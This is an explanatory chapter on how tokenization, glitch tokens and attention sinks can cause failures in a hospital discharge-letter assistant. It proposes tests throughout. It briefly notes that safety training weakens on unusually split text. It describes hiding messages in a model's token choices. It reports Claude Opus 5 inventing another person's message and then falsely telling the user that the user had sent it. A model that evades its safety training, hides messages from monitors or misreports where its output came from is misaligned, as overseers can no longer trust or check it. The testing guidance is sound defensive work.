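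The way a number is written also affects a model's accuracy. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that correctly placed commas did not hurt some models and helped others, while less common formats generally lowered accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly with every kind of formatted number.

### A wrong letter or a stray space

A typo can change a word's tokens far more than it changes the word's appearance. With the four merges above, "lowest" becomes "low" and "est". The misspelling "lowset" becomes "low", "s", "e" and "t", because the merges that build "est" no longer apply.

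Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, measured the effect of typing errors on 18 open models in 12 languages. Their program imitates real slips, such as hitting a neighbouring key. With an error in every tenth word, the Qwen models' average score on a reading test fell from just over 50 to about 45. The same errors hardly affected how well they judged whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models generally lost less accuracy, but they still lost some. The program never altered numbers, so the results don't apply to mistyped doses.

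Medical results are mixed. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites an earlier test in which three wrong characters in the text did not make GPT-4 worse at answering clinical questions. But it also cites a report that small spelling errors in drug names can lead to prescribing mistakes. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a newer system that turns doctors' questions about clinical trials into database queries. A typing error in a clinical term lowered its accuracy by 5.9 percentage points, while brand names and abbreviations made almost no difference. This is plausible because brand names and standard abbreviations are common in training text, while any particular misspelling is rare.

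A single space can also change a model's answer. Tang and colleagues asked a model about "fort awesome", an icon library, and got a sensible answer. When they wrote the name as one word, the model described a game about building forts. The joined form has its own vocabulary entry, which the model handles badly.

A space is particularly likely to cause trouble at the end of a prompt. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why with the unfinished phrase "natural language processin". The obvious next letter is "g", but Llama 3.2 1B gives it a probability of only 0.002. In training, "processing" was always a single token, so the pieces "process" and "in" were never followed by "g". A space at the end of a prompt causes the same problem because the next word's token normally includes the space before it.

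Users who write English can mostly avoid ending a prompt partway through a token by ending it on a complete word. That does not work in Chinese, where 14 to 25 per cent of word boundaries fall inside a token, or in program code, where tokens often combine several punctuation marks. Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the start of the answer, cut off at such a boundary. Accuracy fell by 60 to 95 per cent, and larger models did no better. A method that considers every token sequence compatible with the prompt restored accuracy to 100 per cent.

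Users of chat assistants rarely encounter this problem, because the software puts a marker after the user's message. It could occur in the discharge assistant if the hospital's program starts the letter, for instance with "Allergies:" and a space, and has the model continue it.

### Other ways to split the same text

The 14-entry vocabulary allows nine ways of writing "lowest", because the first half can be written in three ways ("low", "lo" + "w", or single letters) and so can the second. The tokenizer always produces the same one, called the canonical split, and the model trains almost entirely on canonical splits.

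Models cope better than one might expect when text is split into tokens in a way the tokenizer would not normally produce. Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 English benchmarks using randomly chosen splits. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4 per cent of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7 per cent and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1 per cent. With one character per token, they kept 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 per cent, in the same order.

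This tolerance comes from post-training. Models that had only been pretrained answered oddly split questions with garbled text. Zheng and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of words, one misspelt and the other correct but oddly split, and it did little better than guessing when asked which was misspelt. An odd split apparently affects the model much as a typing error does, and post-training teaches it to answer fluently anyway.

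Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment in 27 languages. When text was split at random, performance fell on average by 23.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4 per cent for Qwen3 8B and 9.9 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Llama's drop was roughly twice what Zheng and colleagues had found in English, though the tasks were different. Safety training can also be less effective on text split in an unusual way.

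Ordinary input gets the canonical split, so a hospital will rarely meet this problem unless somebody modifies the tokenizer after training. But a model can produce unusual splits in its own writing. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) told open models to replace marked words in news articles. Sometimes the output contained different tokens that spelled the same word, such as "H" and "IV" for "HIV". The researchers interpret this as the model treating a change of tokens as a change of word, because models often produced a real replacement once the researchers blocked the alternative tokens. A hospital that asks its assistant to replace brand names with generic ones should therefore check the finished text for remaining brand names.

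### Languages that take more tokens

A tokenizer merges the pieces of text that most often appear together in its sample, so a language with little text in that sample gets few merges, and its words stay in small pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi found that Qwen3's tokenizer splits text in nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil, Nepali and Armenian, almost into single characters.

Providers commonly charge by the token, so a record that takes twice as many tokens in one language as in another costs more to process. It also takes up twice as much of the context window, and attention has about four times as many pairs of tokens to compare.

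Quality can suffer too. Ghosh and Jyothi found that languages with more tokens per word lost more accuracy when text was split at random. Their averages leave out the nine languages above, whose canonical split is already so fine that few alternatives remain. Zhao and colleagues also found that models tolerate typing errors better in languages with plenty of training data.

It is hard to tell how much of this the tokenizer causes, because a language with few merges usually has little training text as well. Ghosh and Jyothi avoided this problem by comparing questions within English. When they changed how the questions were split, those with more tokens per word were more likely to be answered wrongly. The cause matters less to the hospital than the fact that tests on English records give little evidence of how a model will handle a referral letter in Bengali.

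### Two components, two tokenizers

The parts of a deployed system usually exchange text, and each model splits that text into tokens again. Even with the same tokenizer, the new tokens may differ from the ones the original model wrote. A model can write "nobody" as two tokens, "no" and "body", but the tokenizer turns the finished word into one token.

In *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, Yan and Murawaki (2025) had three models write texts, then split those texts into tokens again. Usually fewer than 0.5 per cent of the tokens differed from those the model had generated, but 34 to 66 per cent of 400-token texts, depending on the model, had at least one difference.

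When a model's output is split into tokens again, the tokens can differ from the ones the model generated. This makes no difference to a human reader, but it matters to a program that relies on the number or order of tokens. Yan and Murawaki studied one such program that hides a message in the model's choice of tokens. The receiver failed to recover about 5 to 10 per cent of the messages. A program can guard against this by checking after each new token that the text still splits the same way. In *Look It Up* (2026), this check took 0.7 milliseconds per token with Llama 2 7B.

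Mismatches are far more common between two different tokenizers. Suppose the hospital has a program that shortens long records to fit the model's context window, but counts tokens with the previous model's tokenizer. The new model's tokenizer produces 15 per cent more tokens from the same record. The program therefore passes on a record that is too long, and the software around the model cuts off the end, where the allergies are listed. Each part has worked as its developers specified, but in STPA terms, the shortening program's process model does not match reality.

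A similar error can happen when one component reports that the allergy is at tokens 410 to 415 and another looks up those positions with a different tokenizer. The hospital can prevent both errors by having components exchange text and character positions, and by counting tokens only with the receiving model's tokenizer. It needs to repeat the check whenever it changes the model.

A second model that checks the draft is less likely to misread a dose because of the same split if it comes from another family and uses a different tokenizer, although none of the studies above measured this. An ordinary program that compares characters is better than any model for checking whether a code or dose in the letter matches the record, because it does not use tokens.

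### Testing a hospital record

A loss scenario for UCA-1, in which the draft omits a recorded allergy, might now read: "The record spells the drug 'penicilin', the tokenizer splits the misspelling into unfamiliar pieces, and the model leaves the drug out of the list of allergies." The hospital can test this scenario, along with other triggering conditions that come from tokenization. Wrong doses and codes would need to be listed as separate unsafe control actions.

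| In the record | What may go wrong | Simple test |
|---|---|---|
| A drug code such as J01CE02 | The code splits unevenly, and J01CE01 is a different penicillin | Have a program extract the codes from record and letter and compare every character |
| A change of dose from 0.5 mg to 0.25 mg | The last pieces are 5 and 25, so a reduction may look like an increase | Use dose changes in which the smaller number has more digits, and check whether the letter gets the direction right |
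| 10000, 10,000 or 10 000 units | Each format splits differently | Write the same quantity in every format the hospital uses and compare the values in the letters |
| "mcg", "µg" or "5mg" without a space | One unit has several token sequences, and confusing micrograms with milligrams changes a dose a thousandfold | Vary only the way the unit is written, convert every dose to micrograms and compare |
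| A misspelt drug or allergy | The word loses its usual tokens | Remove, swap or replace one letter in each recorded allergy and count the letters that omit it |
| Notes in another language | The record takes more tokens and may no longer fit | Translate a set of records, count their tokens and compare the allergies in the letters |

Each test needs a pair of records that differ in one detail. If the assistant also omits the allergy when the spelling is correct, the misspelling is not the cause. The hospital should run each version several times, because the assistant can write different letters from the same record.

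The hospital can run this test on artificial notes instead of real patients' data. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that writes such notes and adds abbreviations, swapped or missing letters and double spaces. It gives each invented member of staff a different rate of typing errors, as on a real ward. Random errors will seldom fall in the name of an allergy, so the hospital should place them there deliberately.

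A small test may miss a rare failure even if it would catch a common one. If the assistant omitted 1 per cent of misspelt allergies, the hospital would need to test about 300 independent records with misspelt allergies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one omission.

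## Glitch tokens

A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that makes a model behave abnormally, often because the entry was rare or absent in training. The string may look harmless, but the model misreads it, replaces it with another word or stops writing. A misspelt drug name also causes trouble, but because it has no token of its own.

### Two collections of text

Developers first build the tokenizer by running byte-pair encoding on one collection of text, then train the model on another, which is usually larger and more heavily filtered. A string that is frequent in the first collection gets its own token, even if it hardly occurs in the second. The token's embedding starts as random numbers, and training mostly adjusts the embeddings of tokens that occur in the text. The embedding therefore stays nearly untrained, and the rest of the model never learns how to process it.

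Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found glitch tokens by accident. They had clustered the embeddings of GPT models and were looking up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same odd strings kept turning up, whatever the cluster was about. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and when they asked it to repeat "TheNitromeFan", it answered "182".

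Several of the strings were Reddit usernames. According to a commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, these users had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments in a forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. That made the names frequent enough for the tokenizer to give them their own tokens, but a later filter probably removed the comments from the training text.

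Byte-pair encoding also leaves intermediate fragments in the vocabulary. To build "TheNitromeFan", it must first build "TheNitrome", which remains as a token even though the tokenizer nearly always uses the longer one. A single document can be enough to create an entry. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several odd tokens in the programming model StarCoder2 to one file of word-game solutions that included Swiss German dialect words.

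### Signals in the weights

Land and Bartolo also turned the search into a procedure for any model with downloadable weights:

1. **Check the tokenizer.** A program turns each entry into text and splits that text again. If a different token comes out, no ordinary input can produce the entry, and the program sets it aside. It also sets aside entries that hold only part of a character.
2. **Rank the remaining entries by their embeddings.** Many developers shrink all parameters slightly at every training step. An embedding that no text ever adjusts then drifts towards zero, so the shortest vectors are the most suspect. Some models use the same matrix for reading tokens and for scoring possible next tokens, which spoils this signal. For those, the program compares each vector's direction with the average of entries known to be unused.
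3. **Ask the model to repeat the string.** The program does this for the most suspect 2 per cent. It confirms an entry if the model gives it a probability below 1 per cent in every prompt.

The ranking closely followed how often each token occurred in the training data of OLMo, a model whose developers publish that data. Testing only the top 2 per cent of the ranking found about nine in ten of the tokens that testing the whole vocabulary found.

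| Model | Vocabulary | Entries tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

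The best evidence that glitch tokens come from a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's is a comparison of GPT-NeoX and OLMo. GPT-NeoX's developers built their tokenizer from the same dataset they used to train the model. OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer almost unchanged but trained their model on other text, and it has about 18 times as many confirmed glitch tokens. In Qwen1.5, more than four in five of the candidates tested were confirmed as glitch tokens, so testing more candidates would probably have found more.

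The signs of a glitch token in the weights vary between models. Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens close to the centre of all token embeddings in GPT-J, but the follow-up post *SolidGoldMagikarp II* reports that in GPT-2 XL they tend to lie as far from the centre as possible.

### Searching for confusion

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, therefore searched for tokens that leave the model uncertain. They asked the model to repeat a token $t$ and wrote the beginning of the answer for it, so that the next token should be $t$ itself. Then they measured the entropy of the model's prediction:

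$$H(t)=-\sum_{v\in V}p(v\mid h(t))\,\log p(v\mid h(t))$$

Here $h(t)$ is the prompt, $V$ is the vocabulary, and $p(v\mid h(t))$ is the probability that token $v$ comes next. The entropy is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one token, and $\log 8\approx 2.08$ when it divides the probability evenly among eight.

Computing entropy for every token would require a separate run of the model for each one. GlitchMiner instead starts from one token, takes the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings, and estimates their entropy from its slope at the starting token. These estimates get less accurate with distance, so the search stays local. GlitchMiner then tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates by asking the model to repeat each one in three differently worded requests. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails all three. The search then moves to the token with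 the highest measured entropy among the eight and repeats the process.

After 2,000 candidates per model, this entropy search had found an average of 980 glitch tokens across ten models, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's ranking. It found far more in Llama 2 7B (532 to 186). It also found more in Llama 3.1 8B (1,164 to 935), although the older ranking had found more after 1,000 candidates. In Qwen2.5 7B, the older ranking found slightly more (1,893 to 1,839). An entropy search probably also misses strings that a model always takes for the same wrong word, because the model is wrong without being uncertain.

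### What gpt-oss revealed about OpenAI's vocabulary

OpenAI does not publish the weights of its main models, but in 2025 it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, its tokenizer has 201,088 tokens and extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used the released weights to look for tokens that might also cause problems in GPT-5, which uses the same basic vocabulary.

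About 936 entries had very short embeddings, the usual sign of a glitch token, but nearly all of these were reserved entries or single bytes that hardly occur in normal text. Almost none were real words. The strange strings were among the entries with the longest embeddings. They included phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, Thai football terms and many words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with what appears to be the Malayalam word for "people". The model had apparently learned roughly what the token meant without learning to write it.

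Finke then gave GPT-5, gpt-oss and their smaller versions 50 of the Chinese entries, and asked each model four times to translate them. The models translated some correctly but failed on many others. Claude 4, the control, translated all of them correctly, so the strings themselves were not obscure. A token's number does not reveal its characters, so the token must have appeared in the training data of any model that can translate it. Finke concludes from this that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites.

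Nobody has explained the long embeddings. One commenter objected that many things affect an embedding's length, and that treating short embeddings as "never trained" assumes training details that OpenAI may not have disclosed. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) examined a different part of gpt-oss, the matrix that scores possible next tokens. A calculation on that matrix alone identified a Chinese string already well known as a glitch token. Miyashita wants developers to run such checks before every release, but finding one known example is weak evidence that the checks reliably detect glitch tokens.

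### Testing every entry

Tang and colleagues tested the entire vocabulary of ten open models without ranking the entries first. They asked each model to repeat every entry, spell it character by character and count its characters. They labelled an entry a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. By this standard, Llama 3.1 8B has 22,026 glitch tokens, or 17.17 per cent of its vocabulary, and Qwen3.8 27B has 29,451, or 11.86 per cent.

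| Model | Fails at least one test | Fails to repeat the entry | Failing entries repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.2% | 9.1% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4% | 7.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.8% | 8.3% | 89.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.4% | 9.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 11.9% | 6.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 12.5% | 7.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 14.2% | 7.4% | 83.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.5% | 9.6% | 81.5% |
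| GLM-4.7 Flash | 13.2% | 7.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 15.8% | 8.6% | 84.5% |

The first column is far too high to be a count of barely trained entries. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 such entries in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size as Llama 3.1 8B. That is about a fortieth of the 22,026 listed for Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the gap comes from the tests, which a model can fail by miscounting letters. Models that read tokens commonly do this even when nothing is wrong with the entry. The model's skill also matters, since Llama 3.1 70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B model but fails on 28 per cent fewer entries.

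Tang and colleagues recalculated their results under narrower definitions. Between 15 and 29 per cent of the labelled entries, depending on the model, failed only the counting test. When they dropped both the counting and spelling tests, 55 per cent of the labelled entries remained. They defend the counting test on the grounds that each model passes it for at least 80 per cent of its vocabulary, which suggests to them that the failures are specific to particular tokens. But models learn the length of each token separately, so they would fail on particular tokens, mostly uncommon ones, even if no entry were a glitch.

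The repetition test on its own still labels 11,733 entries of Llama 3.1 8B, about 21 times Land and Bartolo's figure of 556. The test requires an exact copy, and some failures to produce one are mild. Rumbelow and Watkins sorted their list into about 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". Tang and colleagues also included the partial characters that Land and Bartolo left out. Land and Bartolo tested only the most suspect entries and set a strict threshold, so 556 is probably too low. Their general estimate for severely under-trained entries, 0.1 to 1 per cent of a vocabulary, is still a better guide to how many there are than 12 or 17 per cent.

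The middle column may be the most useful to a hospital, because a wrongly copied name in a discharge letter is a problem whatever caused the model's error.

### Splitting the token again

"Fortawesome", which a model mistook for a fort-building game, works properly when split into "fort" and "awesome". Tang and colleagues tried to repair bad tokens in two models by deleting the merge rules that create them, so that the tokenizer leaves their parts separate. This repaired 37 per cent of the failing entries in Llama 3.1 8B and 41 per cent in Qwen3.8 27B, but it broke so many good entries that the total number of failures rose.

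Removing the merge rule that produces a glitch token also harms normal words that depend on that rule. In Qwen3.8's vocabulary, the fragment "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also needs it to build "Infrastructure". Without the rule, "Infrastructure" splits into three pieces and also fails the tests. Splitting the pieces further didn't solve the problem. The best splitting depth differed between the two models, and each additional level did more damage to normal words.

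Their own method, GlitchPatch, leaves the tokenizer as it is and replaces the number of the bad token afterwards. "Infrastructure" keeps its single token, while "rastructure" on its own reaches the model as other pieces. The preparation takes four steps for each glitch token:

1. List the ways to write the same string with tokens that passed all three tests. These can come from anywhere in the vocabulary, not only from the token's own merge history.
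2. Rank them with a quick estimate, based on how often each piece and each pair of neighbouring pieces fails on a few extra prompts. Keep the best eight.
3. Discard any that fail a fresh repetition, spelling or counting test, and score the others on 12 further prompts.
4. Try the winner on four new prompts. If it fails any of them, leave the original token alone.

The score in the third step weighs repairs against new errors:

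$$U=\frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{m}-\kappa\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_{+}}-\lambda\,\frac{\Delta}{B}$$

The original token passes $m_{+}$ of $m=12$ prompts. The replacement repairs $N_{\text{fix}}$ of the failures, spoils $N_{\text{reg}}$ of the passes, and makes the text $\Delta$ tokens longer, up to a limit of $B=8$. Tang and colleagues set $\kappa$, the weight on spoiled passes, to 2 and $\lambda$, the weight on added length, to 0.02, and they require a score above 0.05. Suppose the original passes 4 prompts, and a replacement that adds one token repairs 7 of the 8 failures but spoils 1 of the 4 passes. Its score is $7/12-2\times 1/4-0.02\times 1/8\approx 0.08$, just above the threshold, because the one spoiled pass subtracts as much as six repairs add.

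On average across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired 85.10 per cent of the failing entries and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.88 to 2.27 per cent. The best of three earlier methods, all of which alter the model or its internal calculations, repaired 70.73 per cent. The broad definition of failure raises GlitchPatch's repair rate only slightly, since the rate is still 82.24 per cent when only failures to repeat an entry are counted.

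The patch made no normal token worse, because its replacement table contains only glitch tokens and a text without any reaches the model unchanged. Patching a text that does contain one can still lead to a worse answer. The patch altered 489 questions across four standard benchmarks, and the model's answers changed from wrong to right on five of them and from right to wrong on two.

Tang and colleagues also tried more realistic tasks, in which five models had to answer a question about a named thing, copy a sentence or complete a piece of code. With a glitch token in the text, average accuracy was 45.2 per cent, and the patch raised it only to 67.8 per cent. About 5 per cent of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens cannot be patched, because the vocabulary has no other way to write them within the limit. The method also needs access to the token numbers, which a hospital sending plain text to a commercial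 model usually lacks.

### Reports about closed models

Lists of glitch tokens go out of date when a company changes its tokenizer. Land and Bartolo found strings that confused Claude 2.1, but none of them confused Claude 3, which apparently had a new tokenizer. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many known strings, and GPT-4o came with a new vocabulary and new problem strings.

Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cite one report for each. Finke's Abkhaz word is a clear case for GPT-5. The GPT-6 report describes an endless loop of repeated tokens, which can have other causes, including the trouble models have with long runs of the same word.

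*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, July 2026) reports that when a user sent Claude Opus 5 only the words "see the below" and, on a new line, a dash, Claude often replied with what looked like somebody else's message, such as a personal confession or a text conversation. Hruss first suspected a leak of other users' prompts, but came to think that Claude was completing an unfinished prompt, as a model does before post-training. When asked where the text came from, Claude consistently answered that the user had sent it.

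Other users had mixed success reproducing this. One got the effect about 70 per cent of the time after changing the kind of dash. Another failed more than 30 times on Claude's website but succeeded with both Opus 5 and Fable through the API. Some suspected that Anthropic had already patched the website.

The behaviour resembles that of a glitch token in its sensitivity to the dash, but in little else. "See", "the" and "below" are among the most common words in English, so their embeddings should be very well trained. Other wordings also produce the effect. "See the math proof below" produces a proof, and one user relied mostly on "see the transcript below". A glitch token causes trouble because of one particular string, whereas these prompts all refer to a text that is missing. One commenter attributed the behaviour to role perception, meaning that the model fails to distinguish the user's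 words from its own. That explanation fits better, though nobody has tested it.

This failure still belongs in a hazard analysis, under a different cause. If the hospital's program sends "see the patient record below" and the record fails to load, the assistant might invent a record and summarise it. Hruss found that the trick fails when the missing text would normally reach Claude as an attached file, so the risk may depend on how the request is worded. Either way, the program should check that the record is there before it calls the model.

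### Scanning a hospital's word list

In a hospital, specialised strings such as database field names are more likely to cause trouble than ordinary English words. Rumbelow and Watkins's list includes "DeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity", which look like field names from online shops' databases. Product names, usernames and codes could also cause trouble. A loss scenario for UCA-1, the draft that omits a recorded allergy, could read: "The record gives the allergy under a brand name that has its own barely trained token, the model treats it as another word, and the draft omits the allergy."

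Such a failure recurs whenever the string appears, although the wrong output may vary. It barely affects average scores. Only 1.9 per cent of the benchmark questions that Tang and colleagues used contained a glitch token, and repairing the tokens changed the models' average score by 0.008 percentage points. If a troublesome brand name occurs in 2 of every 1,000 records, an assistant that always gets it wrong but makes no other mistakes would score 99.8 per cent, while every patient with that name in their record would get a faulty letter. A random sample of 300 records would miss the name about 55 per cent of the time.

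The hospital can find the name much more cheaply by testing words instead of records:

1. Export every distinct string from the fields that the assistant reads, including drug and brand names, allergies, ward codes, usernames and field labels. Keep capitals, punctuation and spaces exactly as they are, because a string can have its own token in one form and not in another.
2. Put each string into a line like those in a real record, and ask the model to copy the line. Use three differently worded requests, as Wu and colleagues did.
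3. Have an ordinary program compare the copy with the original, character by character.
4. For each string that fails, change only its form, for example by adding a space or using small letters. If the model then copies it correctly, the original token is the likely cause.
5. Run the failing strings through the complete assistant and check the letters.

A list of 5,000 strings needs 15,000 short requests, which a program can send overnight. The scan also works on closed models because it doesn't need the weights or the tokenizer. However, a model might copy a brand name correctly but misunderstand which drug it is. For drugs and allergies, a fourth request could ask for the active ingredient, which the program can compare with the hospital's drug database.

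If the hospital runs an open model, it can repair a failing string with a replacement table like GlitchPatch's. With a closed model, it can have its program send the generic name alongside the brand name, or insert the allergy line into the letter without using the model. Either way, it has to repeat the scan when the model changes. Tang and colleagues warn that each of their replacement tables applies to only one version of a model, and that further training requires a new table even if the tokenizer stays the same. When a new product name enters the database, the hospital only has to test that name, with three requests on the same day.

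## Attention sinks and repeated words

When asked to keep repeating a word, some models eventually stop and write something unrelated, even if nothing is wrong with the word's token. The cause involves attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much attention but contribute little information. In most transformers, the first token of a text becomes a sink, whatever that token is.

### Where unneeded attention goes

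Softmax makes each attention head divide all of its attention among the tokens, even when none of them is relevant to that head. This is often the case, because many heads respond only to particular kinds of input. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes one head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes, and another in Llama 2 7B that is active on program code and dormant on Wikipedia text.

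Suppose a dormant head has 100 tokens to choose from and all of them score 0. Each receives 1 per cent, so the head outputs the average of 100 value vectors, and the model adds this irrelevant mixture to the current token's vector. Now suppose the first token scores 9 and the other 99 still score 0. The first token's share is

$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+99}\approx\frac{8103}{8202}\approx 0.988$$

and the other 99 tokens divide the remaining 1.2 per cent. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing.

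The sink therefore works as an off switch, and a relevant token can turn the head back on. If one of the 99 tokens scores 12, it takes 95.2 per cent of the attention and the sink drops to 4.7 per cent. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, write the head's output $o$ as

$$o=(1-a_{\text{sink}})\sum_{j\neq\text{sink}}\tilde a_j v_j$$

Here $a_{\text{sink}}$ is the sink's share, $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, and $\tilde a_j$ is that token's share after rescaling the non-sink tokens' shares to sum to one. The factor in front is 0.012 when the head in the example is off and 0.95 when it is on. In the standard models that Fu and colleagues examined, the first token's value vector was close to zero, and setting it to exactly zero hardly affected performance.

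Sinks can take up a large part of a model's attention. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7 per cent of all attention on average, and 83 per cent in one layer. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often gets more attention than any other in 98 per cent of heads. This is a reason to distrust displays that explain an answer by highlighting the words a model attended to, since the most attended token may have contributed nothing.

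### Massive activations

Sinks usually occur with massive activations, which are entries in a token's vector that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers add very large numbers to a few entries of the first token's vector. These numbers persist through the middle layers until one or more layers near the end cancel them by adding equally large numbers with the opposite sign. The token's position matters far more than its content. When Sun and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary first, more than 98 per cent of the tokens developed massive activations in each of seven models.

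Before each attention step, the model normalises every vector, rescaling it to a standard length. A vector dominated by a few very large entries is then almost the same whichever token it came from. Its key is nearly constant too, so an attention head can learn queries that match it every time.

Sinks and massive activations can also occur separately. Sun and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing one thing at a time. In the table, the sink ratio measures how widespread sinks are, and perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text.

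| Version | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| DynamicTanh, a function that limits each entry separately, instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| A gate on each head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Training only on predictions at least 1,024 tokens into the text | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

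Extra normalisation and DynamicTanh removed most of the extreme activations but kept the attention sinks. Training only on predictions far into a text removed most of the sinks but kept the extreme activations. None of the changes made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

### Why models form sinks

Ran-Milo proved that a softmax model needs an attention sink for one kind of task. Each sequence contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the first, and everywhere else it must output zero. For any small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if a model with a single attention layer has a low enough worst error, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every position other than the trigger gives the first token at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention.

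The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a position where the output should be zero gives noticeable attention to an ordinary token. The output can stay near zero only if that token's value vector is nearly zero. But the same vector must supply the token's content to the average when the trigger appears, so it cannot be nearly zero. The first token's value vector can be, because the average excludes that token.

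The theorem's assumptions are fairly strong. Separate entries of each vector mark the first token, the trigger and all other tokens, the remaining entries are independent random numbers, and the model has only attention layers. If the model has more than one layer, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer and at one position. Ran-Milo also shows that a model can solve the task exactly, with no sink, if it replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the shares to sum to one. The sum-to-one rule is therefore the reason for the sink in this task.

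It is less clear how much of ordinary language works like this task. The model that Sun and colleagues trained only on predictions far into a text still used softmax, but it had far fewer sinks than the standard version and predicted text just as well. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, also reduced sinks without changing the architecture. Their tiny models, with about a million parameters, gave the first token 31.6 per cent of their attention when trained to predict every token, and 4.9 per cent when trained to predict only the answer to a question. Both versions were poor at the task, though. They answered about a third of the questions correctly, while picking a value from the text at random would get a quarter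 right.

How a sink forms also depends on the model. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, altered one component of GPT-2 at a time and measured how much attention the first token received from tokens in the second half of a text. Normally it received 56.3 per cent. Giving the first token the second token's position vector reduced this to 1.7 per cent, but erasing the first token's own embedding left it at 56.1 per cent. GPT-2's sink therefore comes from its learned position vectors. It also depends on a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query, since removing it reduced the figure to 25.1 per cent.

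Llama 2 adds no position vectors to its embeddings, yet it forms sinks too. According to Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, the first token begins to differ from later ones in the first attention layer. It can attend only to itself, so it receives a single value vector, while later tokens receive averages of several, which vary less. A few neurons in the next feed-forward network respond to the unaveraged vector and produce massive activations. To test this, Li and colleagues prevented a later token from attending to anything before it, and that token became a sink too.

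Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that a repair designed for one architecture may fail on another. If architectures form sinks for the same reason but in different ways, that would explain both the proof and these experiments.

### Gates and learned sinks

If a sink serves to switch off an attention head, a model with a dedicated way to do this should not need sinks. Qiu and colleagues gave each head a gate that multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's vector. With the gates, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the average largest activation fell from 1,053 to 94. The model also predicted text slightly better.

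How much the gate reduces attention to the first token depends on its design. When all heads shared the same gate values, the first token still received 30.1 per cent of the attention. When Qiu and colleagues prevented the gate from going below 0.5, so that it could never close, the figure was 45.1 per cent. When the gate was computed from each value vector, without regard to the current token, the figure was 29.7 per cent.

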